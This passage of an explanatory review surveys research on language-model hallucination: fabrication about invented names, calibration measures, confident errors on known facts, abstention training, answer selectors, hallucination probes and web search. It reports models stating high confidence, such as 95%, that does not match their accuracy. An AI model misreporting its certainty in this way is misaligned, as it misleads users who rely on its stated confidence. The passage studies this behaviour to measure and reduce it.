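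The error is probably in the wording. The preprint at one point defines the false acceptance rate backwards, as the share of cases in which the model does not accept the invented thing as real. By that definition, the lowest rate would mean the most fabrication, and the two statements would agree. But the preprint's tables use the ordinary definition, so this is only a guess. The version that Bang and colleagues published at the ACL conference corrects the definition and leaves the comparison of places out of its main text. The result is therefore not evidence for or against a middle peak. Even a clear result would apply only to the familiarity of the place, since the businesses and events had no coverage.

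### Questions that invite an answer

Models fabricate far more about some invented names than others. Bang and colleagues also recombined parts of real names into 8,000 nonexistent species and medicines. GPT-4o treated 66% of these as real, compared with 19% of the made-up businesses, events and products, and all 13 models showed a difference in the same direction. Familiar parts may make a whole name seem familiar. A species name also contains information that a model can use in its answer. A Claude model described the nonexistent "Koponeniella brandegeei" as a plant of the genus Koponeniella, which anyone could infer from the name, and added that it was native to Mexico.

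Whether a model fabricates an answer also depends on the kind of fact requested. In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) made up 200 subjects for each of 15 relations, such as a landmark's country or a company's chief executive. Since none of the subjects existed, the researchers counted any specific answer as a fabrication. One model, for example, placed the nonexistent Tedoso Hall in the United States.

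They expected more fabrication for relations that a single simple formula can capture. For real pairs of subject and answer, they took the model's internal representation of the subject, s, and of the answer, o. They then fitted

ô = Ws + b

where ô is the predicted answer and the same matrix W and vector b apply to every subject. They tested the formula on pairs they had held back and scored each relation's linearity as the average of

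cos(ô, o) − cos(s, o)

Here cos is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. The score is high when the formula moves a subject's representation much closer to that of the right answer. In Lu and colleagues' examples, a landmark's country scored 0.94 and a star's constellation 0.92, compared with 0.69 for a person's father and 0.62 for a company's chief executive.

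Models fabricated more often for relations with higher scores. The correlation was 0.58 to 0.84 in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, 0.90 in a Mistral model with 24 billion and 0.58 in one with 123 billion. Lu and colleagues suggest that a formula that works for any subject also produces a plausible answer for an invented one, and that without such a formula the model has no ready answer and is more likely to decline.

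The correlation doesn't establish this mechanism, because relations such as a landmark's country also have a few very common answers, which makes guessing easy. Lu and colleagues found that linearity seems to add predictive power beyond this effect, but they couldn't fully separate the two. Each correlation is also imprecise because it is based on only 15 relations.

If the pattern holds, fabrication in the same model could fall steadily as coverage rises for some questions and peak at moderate coverage for others. A model that names a country for any landmark has a high attempt rate at every level of coverage. A model that declines to name the head of an unfamiliar company may still invent one for a company that appears a few times in its training data. High linearity can also accompany accuracy, however. When Lu and colleagues asked about real subjects, models' answers were more often right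 for relations with higher linearity scores. This fits the earlier finding on PopQA that models could often name the country an obscure place was in.

Post-training can change how often a model tries to answer the same questions. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B declined 34% of the questions about made-up subjects, while the post-trained version declined 80%. Any answer about a made-up subject is a fabrication, so fabrication fell from about two thirds to about a fifth only because the model answered less often. Post-training of this kind could remove fabrications about the most obscure subjects but leave those about moderately known ones. Fabrication would then be most common for moderately known subjects, instead of falling steadily as subjects become better known.

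## Whether a narrow spread means the answer is right

The guessing view implies that a narrow spread is a sign that a model's answer is right, so a user who asks several times and always gets the same answer can trust it. How far this holds depends on two properties that are easy to confuse: whether the model's confidence matches its accuracy on average, and whether its confidence is higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

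### Measuring calibration

To draw a reliability diagram, researchers sort a model's answers by confidence into groups, usually ten, and plot each group's accuracy against its average confidence. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal show overconfidence, and points above it show underconfidence.

The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. It is the average gap between accuracy and confidence, with each group weighted by its share of the answers:

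ECE = sum over groups of (answers in group / all answers) × |accuracy − average confidence|

The table works this out for an invented model that answers 100 questions, using three groups.

| Average confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 50 | 40 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.075 |
| 0.75 | 30 | 18 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.045 |
| 0.55 | 20 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.010 |

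The ECE is 0.13, meaning this model's confidence is 13 points too high on average. Its AUROC is 0.65 with ties counted as half, so a right answer usually, but far from always, has higher confidence than a wrong one.

Suppose another model also gets 68 of the 100 questions right but assigns every answer a confidence of 0.68. Its ECE is a perfect zero, but its AUROC is 0.5, no better than chance. Its confidence is calibrated but doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, just as the forecaster who announces the yearly average chance of rain every morning doesn't distinguish wet days from dry ones.

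The overconfident model is easier to fix. Changing its confidence scores from 0.95 to 0.80, 0.75 to 0.60, and 0.55 to 0.50 would bring its ECE to zero and leave its AUROC at 0.65. Relabeling can't help the other model, because it gives the same confidence to all its answers, right or wrong. Even after the correction, 10 of the 50 answers in the overconfident model's top group are wrong, and they have the same confidence score as the 40 right ones.

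*Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2026) compares several ways of scoring Llama 3.1 8B's answers to TriviaQA questions. One baseline method had an excellent calibration error (ECE) of 0.013, but its AUROC was 0.495, which means its scores separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance.

ECE also depends on how many groups the researchers use, and *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) warns that uniformly high confidence can produce a low ECE when accuracy is high. For this reason, *Truth in Contrast* (2026) reports ECE together with AUROC and the Brier score. The Brier score is the average of

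(confidence − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower scores are better. It penalizes both poor calibration and a failure to separate right answers from wrong ones. The two invented models score almost the same, 0.221 and 0.218, for opposite reasons. The Llama method scored 0.249, about what it would have earned by giving every answer a confidence of 50%.

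### Three kinds of confidence

Researchers use the word "confidence" for at least three quantities. One is token probability, which comes directly from the next-token distribution. Some studies use the probability of the answer's first token, and others average over all its tokens. If "Charles" has a probability of 0.90 and "Darwin" 0.99, the average is 0.945, but the probability of the whole name is only 0.89. The difference can be much larger for a wrong answer. If the first name has a probability of 0.40 and the surname 0.95, the average is 0.68, but the probability of the full name is 0.38.

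Agreement is the share of sampled answers that have the most common meaning. It uses the same samples as semantic entropy but counts only the largest group. Stated confidence is the number a model writes when asked how sure it is.

Only token probability and agreement across repeated answers measure the spread. The model generates its stated confidence as text, and post-training can make it likely to write "95%" however spread out its answers are. For the composer's birthplace, the token probability of "Vienna" is 0.60 and about 60 answers in 100 name Vienna, but the model could still write that it is 95% sure.

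### Before and after post-training

Early results from Anthropic were encouraging. Kadavath and colleagues had a model judge one of its own answers and recorded P(True), the probability it gave to "true". P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50% without worked examples in the prompt, but reasonably calibrated with 20. On short-answer tasks, it improved further when the prompt also listed five answers the model had sampled, so that the model could compare the proposed answer with alternatives.

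They also trained models to predict P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, from the question alone. For each trivia question, they sampled 30 answers and used the share that were right as the training target. On new trivia questions, the largest model's P(IK) was well calibrated and had an AUROC of 0.864. Its AUROC was only 0.606 on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. Adding LAMBADA and other tasks to the training data raised this to 0.853. The models could predict to some extent whether they would answer correctly, but a predictor trained on one kind of question worked only partly on others.

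P(True) has since given mixed results. In *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash's stated confidence separated right from wrong answers about tables with an AUROC of 0.812, while its P(True) scored only 0.507, where 0.5 is chance. Two measures of confidence can therefore differ widely in how well they identify the same model's correct answers.

Nearly all of the 2022 results came from base models. When Kadavath and colleagues tested versions trained further with reinforcement learning from human feedback, their calibration looked very poor, but raising the temperature to 2.5 largely repaired it on three tests. This suggests that the training had mostly sharpened the distributions. If it sharpened the composer's distribution by the same factor, the probability of Vienna, the wrong answer, would rise from 0.60 to 0.87 without the model learning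 anything new about him.

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 as evidence that post-training harms calibration even when accuracy improves. The report's calibration plot covered only multiple-choice questions, so it did not show whether post-training also harms calibration when the model answers in its own words.

The best evidence on that point comes from *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025), in which Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues at Apple ran more than 650 tests on four families of models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The tests used trivia, hard factual questions and two sets of math problems. For each question, the researchers sampled 50 answers, grouped them by meaning and used the level of agreement as the measure of confidence.

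Base models that answered directly, even the smallest, were well calibrated in nearly all the tests. More accurate models were no better calibrated. Post-trained models were often overconfident, and a comparison of three versions of Mistral 7B suggests that preference training was responsible. The base version and one fine-tuned on sample responses were better calibrated, while a version also trained on preferences between responses was significantly miscalibrated.

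Nakkiran and colleagues explain this by arguing that pretraining should remove any miscalibration that is easy to correct. A similar argument applies to δ, the measure of miscalibration in the statistical theory of fabrication. Miscalibration in the agreement between answers is easy to correct only if the network can estimate how its answers will be distributed before it starts writing. Preference training doesn't minimize the same penalty, so there is no reason for it to preserve calibration.

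Results on math problems supported the explanation. Base models were no longer well calibrated when they reasoned step by step, because they couldn't predict their final answers in advance. On grade-school problems, the most common answer was almost always right but often made up only a modest share of the samples. The most common answer can therefore be reliable even when the spread is wide, and a narrow spread doesn't rule out an error.

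These results support the guessing view for base models, where answers with 90% agreement are right about 90% of the time. But a model that is calibrated on a whole test may not be calibrated on every kind of question in it. Suppose that, among answers with 80% agreement, those about famous subjects are right 95% of the time and those about obscure subjects 65% of the time. If there are equally many of each, the model is perfectly calibrated on these answers overall but badly overconfident about obscure subjects.

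The chat format may also contribute to overconfidence. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) notes that earlier studies tested post-trained models only in that format, so they couldn't separate the effect of the format from the effect of post-training. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion* reports that post-trained models are significantly more confident in an answer when the conversation presents it as their own than when the user supplies the same answer.

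### Stated confidence in current models

Recent models greatly overstate their confidence on short factual questions. *MSQA* (2026), a test with questions from many languages and cultures, found that most models were right only 20% to 50% of the time when they reported more than 90% confidence. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 39 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest model overall, 59 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 68 for Qwen3-Next. The paper describes GPT-5.2 in its high setting as reasonably calibrated, but that model's ECE was still 34 points.

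Gemini 3.1 Pro looks much better in another test. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and asked for a probability with each answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 both had a Brier score of 0.103 (lower is better), about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question (0.105). Five of the 15 models scored worse than 0.1875, the expected score for picking options at random and stating 25% confidence.

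The kinds of question may explain much of the difference. No model could answer a quarter of the questions in ConfidenceBench from memory, such as the color of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. The better models usually gave these a confidence of 25%, which is the right figure for a blind guess among four options. An ordinary question about an obscure person is harder to recognize as unanswerable from memory, because the training text does contain answers to many similar questions. The Brier score also rewards accuracy, and most of the models did well on the math questions.

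Some models report confidence in such a narrow range that it barely helps distinguish right answers from wrong ones. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models from six companies as agents that work with supplied evidence. In one version of the test, GPT-5.6-sol gave 123 answers with a confidence of at least 90. Their average confidence was 98.5%, but only 83% were right. Claude Fable 5 used the lower part of the scale more. Across the six companies, models gave 72% of their wrong answers with a confidence of 80 or more, and only 9% with a confidence below 50.

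The models in that test worked with evidence, so its figures don't measure how many fabrications from memory are confident. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) found the same pattern on scientific questions with long answers, where post-trained models mostly gave one of a few high scores, which did not correlate with accuracy. A confident tone or a high percentage from a chatbot is therefore weak evidence that an answer is right. It also doesn't show that the chatbot's answers have a narrow spread, since a model can state 95% every time and still give a different answer on each attempt.

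### Obscure subjects and popular wrong answers

Few studies of recent models report the spread separately for rare and common subjects. *SpanUQ* (2026) does so for biographies, grouping people by Wikipedia page views. In its training data, average uncertainty was 0.48 for claims about people with fewer than 10,000 monthly views and 0.16 for those with more than 100,000. A detector that estimates uncertainty from the model's hidden states worked almost as well for the obscure group (AUROC 0.937) as for the famous one (0.953).

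This fits the guessing view, since a model should be less certain about people it has learned little about. But these averages don't show how often the low-uncertainty claims about obscure people were false. That rate may depend on the popularity of both the answer and the subject.

In *Popular but Wrong*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) examined both. They asked six older models to name the director of a film, the performer of a song or the birthplace of a basketball player. They measured popularity by counting how many languages had a Wikipedia page for each person or place. The table gives median popularity for the questions that ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) got wrong, and the last column shows how varied its wrong answers were.

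| Question | Popularity of the right answer | Popularity of the wrong answer given | Distinct answers as a share of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film's director | 21 | 5 | 79% |
| Song's performer | 31.5 | 39 | 82% |
| Player's birthplace | 75 | 186 | 13% |

The birthplace errors resemble the composer example, since ChatGPT repeatedly named a small set of well-known cities. The film results don't fit the claim in the paper's abstract that wrong answers tend to be more popular or more closely associated with the subject. ChatGPT's typical wrong director was less popular than the right one and appeared with the film in fewer Wikipedia articles.

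Confidence in wrong answers was high, averaging 0.765 across the models and questions. Ni and colleagues measured confidence by averaging the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer, so the easily predicted later parts of names may explain some of this. When ChatGPT named the wrong performer for a song, its confidence tended to be higher if that performer appeared in more documents with the song. The correlation was 0.66 after controlling for the popularity of the song and the performer. For the other five models, it ranged from 0.14 to 0.46. Birthplace questions showed no consistent relationship, perhaps because players and cities rarely appear together.

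A popular wrong answer can therefore narrow the spread even when the subject is obscure. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) found a similar problem in multiple-choice questions. Accuracy fell from 45% when models chose an unpopular option to 3% when they chose a very popular one, while average confidence stayed between 0.54 and 0.59. Some of the questions used popular wrong options as traps, which exaggerates the fall in accuracy, but the models' confidence did not drop noticeably when they chose those options. When "none of the above" was correct, the models chose it 11% of the time and the most popular name 34% of the time.

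Information about coverage can partly make up for what the spread leaves out. When Ni and colleagues combined token probabilities with their popularity measures, average confidence in wrong answers fell from 0.765 to 0.254 and the ECE fell from 0.356 to 0.050. Overall agreement between confidence and correctness improved less, from 77% to 84%. *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection* (2025) counted how often short word sequences occur in a model's training text. On their own, these counts predicted errors only weakly, but they added useful information when token probabilities were unreliable.

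### Confident errors about known facts

A confident error is less surprising when the model has learned something false, but two studies looked for confident errors about facts that the model had just recalled correctly. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) found that 10% to 40% of the errors on such facts were confident. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) repeated the work with more natural prompts.

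Both studies first tested what each model could recall. HACK used questions from TriviaQA and from Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches. Versions of Llama, Mistral and Gemma with 7 to 9 billion parameters answered each question six times, once with greedy decoding and five times with sampling at temperature 0.5. The prompt included three worked examples. A fact counted as known only if all six answers matched the answer key. About 66% of the TriviaQA questions and 31% to 35% of the Natural Questions met this standard.

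The researchers then put the known questions into new prompts and recorded the errors. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, had correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but it answered "Arctic fox" when the prompt also asked for "truthful and meticulously accurate" responses. Across models and types of prompt, the error rate on known facts ranged from about 4% to 14%.

Six right answers out of six is a demanding test, but the low temperature makes it easier to pass. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.70 and a wrong one 0.30. At temperature 0.5, the right answer's probability rises to 0.84, and five samples will all be right about 43% of the time. The model may therefore have given a wrong answer fairly high probability even for some of the "known" facts, as the association view would predict.

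A further experiment provides good evidence for the distinction between known and unknown facts. The researchers shifted the models' hidden states in a direction associated with right answers, which adds no outside information. This corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on known TriviaQA facts but only 5% to 7% on unknown ones. Most errors on known facts remained, so the experiment couldn't show that every such fact was available to the model.

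To decide which errors were certain, Simhi and colleagues used the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between the two most probable first tokens, and semantic entropy. For each measure they chose the threshold that minimized

wrong answers above the threshold + right answers below it

They set the certainty threshold using equal numbers of right and wrong answers. Using the natural mix, in which errors are rare, would have lowered the threshold, so more errors would have counted as certain.

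Under this rule, 9% to 43% of the errors on known facts counted as certain, depending on the model, the measure and the set of questions. These percentages are averages over seven groups of natural prompts. The table shows the results for Mistral 7B.

| Measure of certainty | Base, TriviaQA | Base, Natural Questions | Post-trained, TriviaQA | Post-trained, Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
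| First-token probability | 17.6% | 39.6% | 22.4% | 28.7% |
| Gap between top two tokens | 18.1% | 42.1% | 21.8% | 27.2% |
| Semantic entropy | 11.2% | 20.0% | 22.8% | 31.2% |

In the base model, semantic entropy classified fewer errors as certain than the token measures did, but this advantage disappeared after post-training. HACK used the older, unweighted formula for semantic entropy, so the later formula might do better.

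These studies sometimes call an answer "certain" when the model isn't very sure of it. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* set the threshold for the base version of Mistral at a first-token probability of 0.5 in one test, so Vienna, at 0.60, would count as certain. The thresholds also differ between models, so the percentages don't show whether post-training made the model more confident in its errors. The underlying probabilities show that it did. About 20% of the base model's errors had a first-token probability of 0.5 or more, while about 20% of the post-trained model's errors had one of 0.9 or more.

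The 9% to 43% is not a share of all errors or of all answers. With certainty measured by first-token probability, errors made with certainty were roughly 1% of the base Mistral model's answers to known questions from TriviaQA and 4% of its answers to known questions from Natural Questions. Errors on facts a model didn't know were far more common, and neither study measured how many of those were made with certainty.

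The obvious objection to *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* is that the researchers looked for prompts that cause mistakes. One prompt was written in the voice of a child with a school project, and another was about two students, Alice and Bob, who need only half marks to pass a test. The Alice and Bob prompt included deliberate spelling mistakes and encouraged guessing, so a wrong answer to it might be a reasonable imitation of Bob.

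HACK largely answers this objection. Its 56 natural prompts included ordinary requests for help and instructions to be accurate, and human raters judged them to be neutral. With a sample of ten of these prompts, the models got 4% to 5% of the known TriviaQA facts wrong and 7% to 11% of the known Natural Questions facts. The Alice and Bob prompt caused only slightly more errors, 4% to 6% on TriviaQA and 9% to 14% on Natural Questions, so misleading prompts can't explain most of the effect.

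All the new prompts, even the natural ones, differed from the knowledge test by adding text to the question and giving one worked example instead of three. Different types of prompt also caused the same model to make errors on partly different questions. The results show that a confident error can replace a known fact after an ordinary change of wording, but the exact rate depends on which wordings the researchers tried.

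Errors made with high certainty were more consistent across prompts than other errors. For the base version of Mistral on Natural Questions, the high-certainty errors under two groups of prompts overlapped by 41%, measured as the number in both sets divided by the number in either. Random sets of errors of the same size overlapped by 14%. The high-certainty errors are therefore unlikely to be noise, and checking answers by rephrasing the question will miss some of them. Gemma 2 27B was about as confident in its errors as the 9-billion-parameter version. All of these models date from 2024, so the rates may not hold for current ones.

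### Asking again on another day

Commercial chatbots can also change their answers over time. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and published its findings in October 2026 as *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. Its staff assessed the replies to 22 questions, from simple facts to disputed topics such as voter ID.

Many of the answers were reliable. Full Fact found clearly inconsistent answers in only a handful of cases, including one in which a model abandoned a coherent answer altogether. A user who asked only once could not have noticed such a change, however sure the reply sounded. But a change between days doesn't prove that a model was guessing, since the company may have updated the chatbot or the chatbot may have found different web pages.

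Full Fact also found chatbots presenting outdated information as current, and rules for one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. Asking again the next day may not reveal errors like these, because a chatbot can repeat the same outdated figure every time.

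## Which remedies work on which errors

If thin coverage causes fabrication, the remedy is to supply the missing facts, either in training or through search. If guessing causes it, the model should decline to answer whenever its probability is spread widely across possible answers, and penalizing wrong answers should encourage this. Declining doesn't help with a confident error that comes from a strong association, because the model puts most of its probability on the wrong answer.

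### Errors that resemble right answers

In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) tested the same remedies on two kinds of error. They had Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B complete 12,293 statements based on Wikidata facts, such as the city where a person was born. For each wrong answer, they blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to the end of the prompt and measured how much the output probabilities changed. They called an error associated if the change was larger than for the average right answer. An example is naming Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace, since his name and the city often appear together. They called all other errors unassociated, such as naming Portland for a person the model has learned almost nothing about.

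Only 16% of Llama's errors were associated, but the share was higher for more popular subjects. For the subjects with the fewest Wikipedia page views, 94% of answers were unassociated errors and 1% were associated errors. For those with the most page views, 34% were unassociated errors and 14% were associated errors.

The researchers then trained Llama to refuse 1,000 questions that had produced unassociated errors, while keeping its right answers to 1,000 others. On new questions, it refused 82% of those that had produced unassociated errors. It also refused 29.5% of the questions it had answered correctly and 28% of those that had produced associated errors. These last two rates are nearly equal, so the model had not learned to tell associated errors from right answers. When the researchers instead trained it to refuse questions that had produced associated errors, its refusal rate for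 such questions rose only to 33%.

The definition of associated errors partly explains this result, because it selects errors that depend on the subject at least as strongly as right answers do. But the definition doesn't involve the answer's probability, and token probability failed on these errors too. It separated unassociated errors from Llama's right answers with an AUROC of 0.86, but associated errors with an AUROC of only 0.49.

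### Training a model on its own confidence

Abstention training usually requires an answer key, so that the model learns to decline questions it gets wrong. Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026), in *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?*, replaced the key with the model's confidence. The method has three steps:

1. The model answers each training question, and a program records the average log probability of the answer's tokens.
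2. For the questions with the lowest averages, "I'm not sure" becomes the new target answer. The other questions keep the model's own answer, right or wrong.
3. Fine-tuning teaches the model to give these targets.

The researchers compared this with the same training guided by an answer key. They tested the models on 700 questions from PopQA and TriviaQA, and another model judged the answers. The last two columns of the table can be calculated from the others if the untrained models answered every question.

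| Model | Wrong share of answers, untrained | Trained with answer key | Trained on confidence | Questions answered after confidence training | Right answers per 100 questions, untrained | Right answers per 100 after confidence training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 70.7% | 40.0% | 38.5% | 19% | 29 | 12 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 59.4% | 21.1% | 17.1% | 28% | 41 | 23 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.5% | 14.9% | 16.4% | 38% | 56 | 32 |
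| Qwen3 1.7B | 75.9% | 31.6% | 28.6% | 8% | 24 | 6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 66.0% | 21.8% | 18.5% | 9% | 34 | 7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 57.9% | 20.8% | 17.9% | 19% | 42 | 16 |

The study found no statistically detectable difference between the two methods on any of the six models. This suggests that the models learned little from the answer key that their confidence didn't already show. An answer key marks confident errors as wrong, so a model that could learn to recognize them should have benefited. The result doesn't prove that the two methods are equally good.

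Both methods withhold many right answers. For each right answer that confidence training removed, it removed between 1.6 and 4.0 wrong ones, depending on the model. Asaria and colleagues put this ratio at roughly seven to one, far above that of any model in the table, so their figure probably comes from a different setting.

The same problem affects the paper's most striking result, that 36% of all questions still got a wrong answer with confidence too high for the method to flag. At the settings in the table, at most about 7% of all questions got a wrong answer, so the 36% must come from a much more permissive threshold, which the paper doesn't specify. A strict threshold suppresses most confident errors too, but it also suppresses the right answers that have similar confidence.

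Abstention loses far fewer right answers for each wrong one it prevents when the subject is obscure. Llama 3.1 8B, presumably before the training, was wrong on 89% of answers in the least popular quarter of the questions and 32% in the most popular quarter. Declining every question in the least popular quarter would lose 11 right answers for every 89 wrong ones prevented, compared with 68 for every 32 in the most popular quarter.

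### Choosing which answers to show

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and train a separate program to decide which of its answers to release. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, compared this with teaching the model itself to abstain. They used Qwen3 14B and a scoring rule with a confidence threshold τ. A right answer earns 1 − τ points, a wrong one loses τ and an abstention earns nothing. At τ = 0.85, one wrong answer cancels out 5.7 right ones.

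To teach the model to abstain, the researchers used reinforcement learning. The model gave eight responses to each question, and training favored those that scored above the average of the others. The researchers tried several versions, and none produced a consistent gain over three training runs. One possible reason is that the penalty often cancels out. If c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and all the responses are answers, the training signal for each response is

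(c − τ) − (average c of the others − τ) = c − average c of the others

The threshold disappears from this expression, so the size of the penalty directly affects training only when at least one response is an abstention. A model that always guesses may therefore keep guessing even if the scoring rule penalizes errors. Kalai and colleagues avoided this problem by stating the penalty in the prompt, which made models more cautious without any training.

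The separate program, called a selector, worked better. It is a fine-tuned copy of Qwen3 14B that reads a question and a proposed answer and estimates the probability that the answer is right. The researchers trained it on 8,000 answers marked right or wrong and calibrated it on 500 other questions. They compared it with P(True), the original model's estimate of whether its own answer is right. The table averages the results at thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85.

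| Method | TriviaQA questions answered | Wrong share of answers | Right answers per 100 questions | Wrong answers per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True), uncalibrated | 71.0% | 35.7% | 46 | 25 |
| P(True), calibrated | 20.2% | 23.0% | 16 | 5 |
| Selector, calibrated | 30.9% | 14.5% | 26 | 4 |

The selector let through about as many wrong answers as calibrated P(True) but 11 more right ones per 100 questions. Compared with uncalibrated P(True), it let through about 19 fewer right answers and 21 fewer wrong ones, which is worthwhile only for someone to whom an error would be very harmful.

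Labels helped here, although they made no detectable difference in the study by Asaria and colleagues. Adjusting the original P(True) scores with the same 8,000 labels gave no improvement, so the gain must have come from what the selector learned about questions and answers. This suggests a trained judge can identify some errors that the model's own confidence does not reveal.

The selector did much worse on the Google searches in NQ-Open. It answered 9.5% of the questions and got 43% of those wrong, so it scored slightly below a program that always abstains. Strict marking explains some of this. One person, with help from ChatGPT, reviewed some of the answers and found many right ones that the automatic marking had rejected. Correcting these brought the score closer to zero but not above it. The researchers had calibrated the selector only on TriviaQA, and its probabilities evidently didn't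 carry over to a different kind of question.

### Flagging invented names as the model writes

Long answers mix true and false details, so declining the whole answer discards the true ones too. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025), Obeso, Arditi and colleagues trained probes to flag individual fabricated names, dates and citations as a model writes them.

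Labeling the training data was the hard part. The researchers wrote thousands of prompts asking for detailed facts, biographies, references and court cases, and collected the models' replies. Claude Sonnet 4 then picked out the names and other specific details in each reply, searched the web for each one, and marked it as supported, not supported or lacking enough information. The last two categories counted as fabricated.

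These labels are noisy. A human annotator agreed with Claude on 84% of a sample of 50. When the researchers planted 904 errors in passages from Wikipedia, Claude caught 81% of them but also flagged 16% of the details they had left unchanged. Some of the probes' apparent mistakes may therefore be due to wrong labels.

The simplest probe is linear, like the one Kossen and colleagues used to predict semantic entropy. It reads the model's hidden state at each token, from a layer near the end of the network, and estimates the probability that the token belongs to a fabricated detail. A name or date gets the highest score among its tokens, because often only part of it is wrong. In "born in 2002", for example, the error may be only in the last two digits. The probe adds almost no computation to generating the text.

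On long replies by Llama 3.3 70B, the linear probe had an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy. A stronger probe, trained together with small additions to the network, reached 0.90. If each method falsely flags 10% of the supported names, the stronger probe catches 72% of the fabricated ones, the linear probe 65% and semantic entropy 39%. The probes had the advantage of training on labels, which semantic entropy doesn't use. The researchers also had to adapt semantic entropy to long text by sampling ten continuations from the point just before each name.

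Probes trained on one model also worked on text by other models, usually with an AUROC only 0.02 to 0.04 lower. Probes trained only on short trivia answers did about 0.10 worse on long replies, so the expensive labeling of long text seems necessary.

A system can also use a probe to stop an answer and abstain. Obeso and colleagues tried this on the short factual questions in SimpleQA. For Llama 3.3 70B, wrong answers fell from 55 to 9 per 100 questions, but right answers also fell, from 21 to 10. They consider this loss too large for practical use.

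### Whether probes catch confident errors

Obeso and colleagues didn't report results for confident errors separately. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) reported them separately for similar probes on short answers. They called an error self-consistent if 15 samples at temperature 0.5 all had the same meaning as the model's greedy answer. Self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly as Qwen and Llama models grew larger, while other errors became much rarer.

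The table shows the range of AUROCs over four models and two sets of questions.

| Method | Errors that vary between samples | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe on the model's own hidden states | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| The same probe combined with one on a second model | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

Semantic entropy fails to detect self-consistent errors almost by definition. The probes catch some confident errors, but less reliably than other errors. Their scores fell further, to between 0.69 and 0.79, when the researchers trained them on one set of questions and tested them on the other.

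Cheang and colleagues got worse results for associated errors, with AUROCs of 0.57 to 0.69 for probes on hidden states. They appear to have probed the model's state before it answered, whereas Tan and colleagues probed it afterward, when the text included the answer. The studies also selected errors differently, which could explain some or all of the gap.

A second model helps detect confident errors because different models often make different ones. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error. Tan and colleagues therefore passed each answer to a second model, trained a probe on that model's hidden states and combined its score with the first model's. Even a 3-billion-parameter second model improved detection for a 7-billion-parameter model, though larger second models helped more. The method should help least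 with falsehoods that both models learned from the same text.

*Verify when Uncertain* (2025) also found that a second model improves detection, even when it is weaker than the first. To save computation, its method uses the second model only when the first model's answers agree moderately. This is sensible for borderline guesses, but it would skip confident errors, where a second model is most useful, because the first model's answers all agree.

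### Supplying the missing facts

Abstention and detection can prevent a wrong answer about the composer's birthplace, but neither can produce "Graz" if the model hasn't learned it. Repeating selected facts in training, as Miao and Kearns did, can only reinforce facts the corpus already contains. Facts missing from the corpus have to come from an outside source, and Mallen and colleagues showed that retrieval helps most with unpopular subjects.

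Web search works very well for short questions. Fan and colleagues note that GPT-5 with reasoning and search answers 95.1% of SimpleQA correctly, which is close to the highest score possible, since about 3% of the test's answer key may be wrong. Their HalluHard conversations are more demanding because models must cite a source for each factual claim. A program then opens the sources, and a claim counts as a hallucination if the source doesn't exist or doesn't support it. For code, the hallucination rate is the share of replies that use something nonexistent.

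| Subject | Claude Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2 with reasoning | GPT-5.2 with reasoning and search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medicine | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Search halved Opus 4.5's average error rate, with almost all of the drop coming from research and medical questions. The rate rose slightly in programming, but that could be chance. The remaining errors were mostly content the cited source didn't support, rather than false references. On research questions, search cut the share of Opus's claims with a false reference from 39% to 7%, and the share with unsupported content from 84% to 29.5%. For GPT-5.2, false references fell from 28% to 6%, but unsupported content fell only from 74% to 52%.

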